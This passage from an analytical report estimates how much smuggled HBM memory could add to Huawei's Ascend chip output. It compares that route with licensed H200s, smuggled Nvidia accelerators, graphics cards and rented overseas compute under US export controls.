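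Unexplained revenue is weak evidence of smuggling, especially in 2026. Memory prices rose so fast that a distributor of Samsung's products could have taken in far more money without selling more chips. Patel and colleagues also thought the two companies' revenue had returned to normal by September 2025, so any later jump may well have another cause.

The estimate depends just as much on the price. If the sellers charged the August spot price of $58 a gigabyte instead of $15, the same revenue would represent enough memory for only about 21,000 chips. The estimate may also count some memory twice, because CoAsia allegedly sold to Faraday and the same stacks could have added to both companies' revenue.

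All of these problems would make the estimate too high, but it covers only two companies, CoAsia and Faraday. The smuggler who described the newer trade runs his own chip design firm, according to Stan, so his sales wouldn't appear in either company's accounts. Epoch AI advises readers to treat its number as a scenario, which seems right, since it covers one possible channel and the November reports describe a different one.

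### Whether the route could carry that much

Each 950DT has four stacks, so 80,000 of them contain 320,000 stacks. At $4,000 each, those stacks would cost $1.28 billion. If a fifth of the packages fail, the buyers need 400,000 stacks, which would cost $1.6 billion. At Epoch AI's $15 a gigabyte, 400,000 stacks would cost $144 million. The actual cost for 2026 would probably fall between these two figures, because the Shenzhen price was only several hundred dollars in late 2025 and then rose.

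Chinese buyers could afford either amount. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than $35 billion of Nvidia graphics cards, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Transport wouldn't be much of an obstacle either, since the bare stacks would total about 29 litres, although the packages around them take up more room.

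Buying the memory would be harder. If 80 percent (an invented figure) of the stacks survived removal, dealers would need to buy 500,000. At August's spot price for the 24-gigabyte size, they would cost about $700 million. Small design firms with no real customers would be conspicuous spending that much. But Huawei got about $500 million of wafers out of TSMC through a single intermediary, so several dealers together might be able to buy this much memory. Judging by the model's figures for Nvidia, it would be roughly 0.4 percent of the world's HBM supply in 2026, and its absence would be easy to miss.

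The workshops would have to process about 2,000 stacks every working day, which is possible but implies a sizeable industry. The Information reports that the technique has begun to catch on among smugglers, which suggests that the trade is still growing and probably hasn't reached that rate.

Nobody has reported the route's volume, so the table shows how much different volumes would add to China's AI hardware. It assumes four stacks per chip, a fifth of packages lost and no change in Huawei's other sources of memory.

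| Working stacks sold in a year | 950DTs | H100-equivalents | Share of Huawei's computing output | Cost at $4,000 a stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.1% | $20 million |
| 50,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.6% | $200 million |
| 400,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 5% | $1.6 billion |
| 2 million | 400,000 | 200,000 | 19% | $8 billion |

The dealers' accounts fit the first two rows well. The third row is plausible if many dealers are involved. The last row would require about 1.5 percent of the world's HBM, even without counting breakage, and small firms probably could not buy that much without a manufacturer noticing.

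Some of the memory may also arrive too late to count towards 2026. The customers in the November reports wanted it for the Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027. Huawei says that chip will do twice as many calculations as the 950DT, but it probably also needs twice as many stacks. The same memory would therefore add about as much computing power as it would in the 950DT, but a few months later.

### Ten times as much in 2028

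Epoch AI also tested an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories. Huawei's output that year would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, which is only 11 percent of Nvidia's projected output.

The result follows from two of the model's other figures. In 2028 Nvidia has 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and its chips do 9.1 times as much calculation for each gigabyte. If $s$ is the amount of smuggled HBM as a multiple of the domestic supply, then

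$$\frac{\text{Huawei's output}}{\text{Nvidia's output}} \approx \frac{1 + s}{11 \times 9.1}$$

With $s$ at 10, Huawei has as much memory as Nvidia but is still nine times behind because its processors are weaker, and smuggled memory cannot improve them.

Huawei would be closer to Nvidia in memory bandwidth. Nvidia's 2028 chips have only 2.9 times as much bandwidth per gigabyte as Huawei's, so in the same scenario Huawei would ship about a third as much memory bandwidth as Nvidia, compared with 11 percent as much computing power. For a company that mainly wants to run models for customers, bandwidth is the more relevant measure.

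The test prices the smuggled memory at $15 a gigabyte and puts its total cost at over $40 billion, which implies about 2.7 billion gigabytes. The table shows the cost recalculated at the November price, along with a smaller case in which smuggled HBM only equals the domestic supply.

| Smuggled HBM in 2028 | Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's | Cost at $15 a gigabyte | Cost at $4,000 per 36 GB stack | Cost at $4,000 per 24 GB stack |
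|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to domestic supply | 2% | $4 billion | $30 billion | $44 billion |
| Ten times domestic supply | 11% | $40 billion | $300 billion | $440 billion |

Epoch AI already considered $40 billion implausible. At the November price, the bill would be at least $300 billion, almost a third of what the nine largest technology companies are investing in AI in 2026. That price depends on scarcity, so it would fall if smuggling reached this scale, but the quantity is impossible anyway. In the model, Nvidia uses 44 percent of the world's HBM in 2028, so smugglers would have to divert about 40 percent.

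### Why foreign memory can still be decisive

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that China has no AI accelerator industry without foreign HBM. They calculated that Huawei could build more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the advanced logic dies that China could make, but at most 300,000 with Chinese memory alone.

Patel and colleagues compared Huawei's output with and without foreign memory, while Epoch AI compared it with Nvidia's. An elevenfold increase would transform China's chip industry but still leave it with about a ninth of Nvidia's output. The older forecast gives a similar result. Five million 910Cs would equal about 3.9 million H100s, or 17 percent of Nvidia's expected output in 2026, but they would need every foreign memory stack Huawei could use.

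The 2026 model and the earlier forecast also give roughly similar figures for how many chips Chinese HBM can supply, although the chips are different. In the 2026 model, half of the Ascends have conventional HBM. About two-thirds of those, or 510,000 chips, rely on stockpiled or smuggled foreign stacks, and the other 240,000 use Chinese HBM.

The 950PR uses no foreign HBM and provides 43 percent of the computing power in the 2026 model, so China would still have an accelerator industry if the smuggling stopped. But it would have far fewer chips suited to training and large-scale decode. Making those chips in quantity depends on foreign HBM, at least until CXMT can supply more.

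### Other sources of computing power

Chinese companies can also get computing power without buying from Huawei. The table compares the main channels in early December 2026. The amounts cover different periods, so they aren't meant to be added together.

| Channel | Known or estimated scale | Position under US rules | Current status |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM smuggled for Ascends | 40,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 | Disputed as far as Hong Kong, and apparently needs a licence beyond it | Active, with unknown volume |
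| Licensed Nvidia H200s | About 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong | Legal with a licence | Nvidia has stopped shipping, and Beijing is withholding large-scale approval |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025 | Illegal | Active, with tighter US rules since November |
| Nvidia graphics cards | More than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s ordered | Legal for approved models | Deliveries unclear |
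| Computing rented abroad | At least 15,000 Blackwell chips in one arrangement | Largely legal until November 2026 | Large providers now face a licence requirement |

#### Licensed H200s

Nvidia's H200 has six stacks of HBM3E, totaling 141 gigabytes. A Chinese company that lawfully buys an H200 gets memory that the US won't let it buy separately, along with a processor about as powerful as two Ascend 950s.

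The US barred H200 exports to China until President Trump agreed to allow them in 2025. Since January 2026 it has considered applications individually, and it has approved sales to ten Chinese companies. It charges a 25 percent tariff on the chips, which pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation, called Hopper, in the quarter ending on 25 October. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without explaining why that the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

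Beijing's own restrictions may be part of the reason. AsiaOne reports that two people told Reuters about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because China hadn't approved large-scale imports. If the number is right, those chips contain 3.6 million stacks of HBM3E, nine times as many as Huawei would need for the 80,000 950DTs with smuggled memory. The H200s would together have about two-thirds of the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output.

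The 600,000 figure is somewhat uncertain. At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000 H200s, so most of the 600,000 must have been sold in other quarters or by other sellers.

One of the sources said several large internet companies have each received about 10,000 H200s. Four such deliveries would have as much computing power as all 80,000 Ascends in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. By late October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market. That is about $112,000 per chip, far more than its memory alone would sell for.

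Chinese companies still want the H200 even though Nvidia released it in 2024. IFP, an American think tank, examined 20 of the most powerful publicly documented AI clusters in December 2025 and found that 18 relied mainly on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200.

Beijing's policy probably adds to the demand for smuggled memory. The Information reported in July that officials might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training, and wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for running models. Chinese processors most need HBM for decode, which is part of running models. If China let in all the H200s stocked in Hong Kong, customers would have less reason to pay $4,000 for a memory stack of doubtful quality.

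#### Smuggled Nvidia chips

Smugglers have probably brought China far more computing power inside complete Nvidia accelerators than as loose memory. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power. That averages roughly 200,000 a year over the three years or so since the first US controls, which is five times the estimate for HBM smuggled in 2026.

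The evidence for this trade is also much better than the evidence for HBM smuggling. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and only the amount above that depends on guesses about what investigators missed. No comparable record of cases supports the estimate for smuggled HBM.

Customs data for 2024 and 2025 show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia on China's side but $0.6 billion of exports to China on Malaysia's, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could account for the $3.2 billion difference, but so could ordinary bookkeeping, because an importing country often records where goods were made, while the exporting country may record only their first destination.

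A complete accelerator is a better product than a recovered stack because it comes with a working processor, memory that nobody has removed and Nvidia's mature software. But it needs a US licence, whereas an exporter who ships the memory with a throwaway processor can at least argue that the shipment is legal. The supply of complete accelerators also seems to be falling behind demand, since the unofficial price of an H200 server roughly tripled in a year. Supply may tighten further because BIS, citing the risk of diversion, has required a licence since 19 November to export advanced AI chips to Malaysia and four other countries, with exclusions for some American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

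#### Graphics cards

Workshops in China are also moving the processor and memory from Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming card, into AI accelerators. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína trükkös módszerrel kerüli meg a HBM-tilalmat* (2026) attributes this to the shortage of AI hardware but gives no volumes. The US bans exports of the standard card to China, where Nvidia offers a modified version, the RTX 5090D V2. Unlike the dealers in the November story, these workshops want the processor as well as the memory.

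The lawful trade in graphics cards could be far bigger. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, which comply with the export rules. If each card scored just under the US licensing threshold of 4,800, it would do about 600 trillion 8-bit calculations a second, and 3 million would have the computing power of about 900,000 H100s. That is slightly more than Huawei's output for 2026. But the companies have only ordered the cards, and Beijing could hold them back, as it has the H200s.

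These cards are unlikely to replace the memory in a 950DT, because graphics cards normally use memory that is faster than LPDDR but much slower than several stacks of HBM. Epoch AI compares the 950PR to a related Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 6000, which has the same bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second and suits prefill. The order works out at about $11,700 a card, close to the $11,900 or so that Huawei was charging for a 950PR in September. Cheap Nvidia cards would therefore compete mostly with the 950PR, the Ascend chip that doesn't need HBM.

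#### Computing rented abroad

In January 2026 BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), so Chinese companies could rent accelerators abroad that they weren't allowed to buy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called this a "path of least resistance" around the limits on physical exports.

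*Remote Access Security Act*, an article by the data-centre services company Introl, gives two examples. Tencent secured access to 15,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips through the Japanese company Datasection, in contracts worth $1.2 billion, and INF Tech rented 2,300 through a data centre in Indonesia. A Blackwell does a little over twice as many 8-bit calculations per second as an H100, so Tencent's 15,000 are equivalent to about 34,000 H100s. That is nearly as much computing power as all the Ascends in the 2026 smuggling estimate would provide.

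It is hard to know how much compute Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents were available for commercial rent worldwide at the end of 2025. Most of that serves customers with no connection to China, but if Chinese companies rented 5 percent of it, they would have 450,000 H100-equivalents, about half of what Huawei will make in 2026.

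In January the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access directly. In November BIS (2026) issued a rule meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing controls. Under the rule, which took effect on 19 November, a supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster.

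"Significant" means a total processing performance of more than 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Both of Introl's examples are well above it. The rule counts linked data centres together, so operators can't avoid the limit simply by dividing the chips among several sites. Operators already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. How strictly BIS can treat older arrangements is uncertain, since Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about their legal status contestable.

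The new control on data centres explicitly excludes HBM, so it doesn't restrict the November route. It may make the memory more valuable. If Tencent lost its 15,000 rented Blackwells, it would need about 67,000 Ascend 950DTs to match their computing power, or about 30,000 to match only their memory bandwidth. Allowing for failed packages, Huawei would need between 150,000 and 340,000 more HBM stacks to build them.
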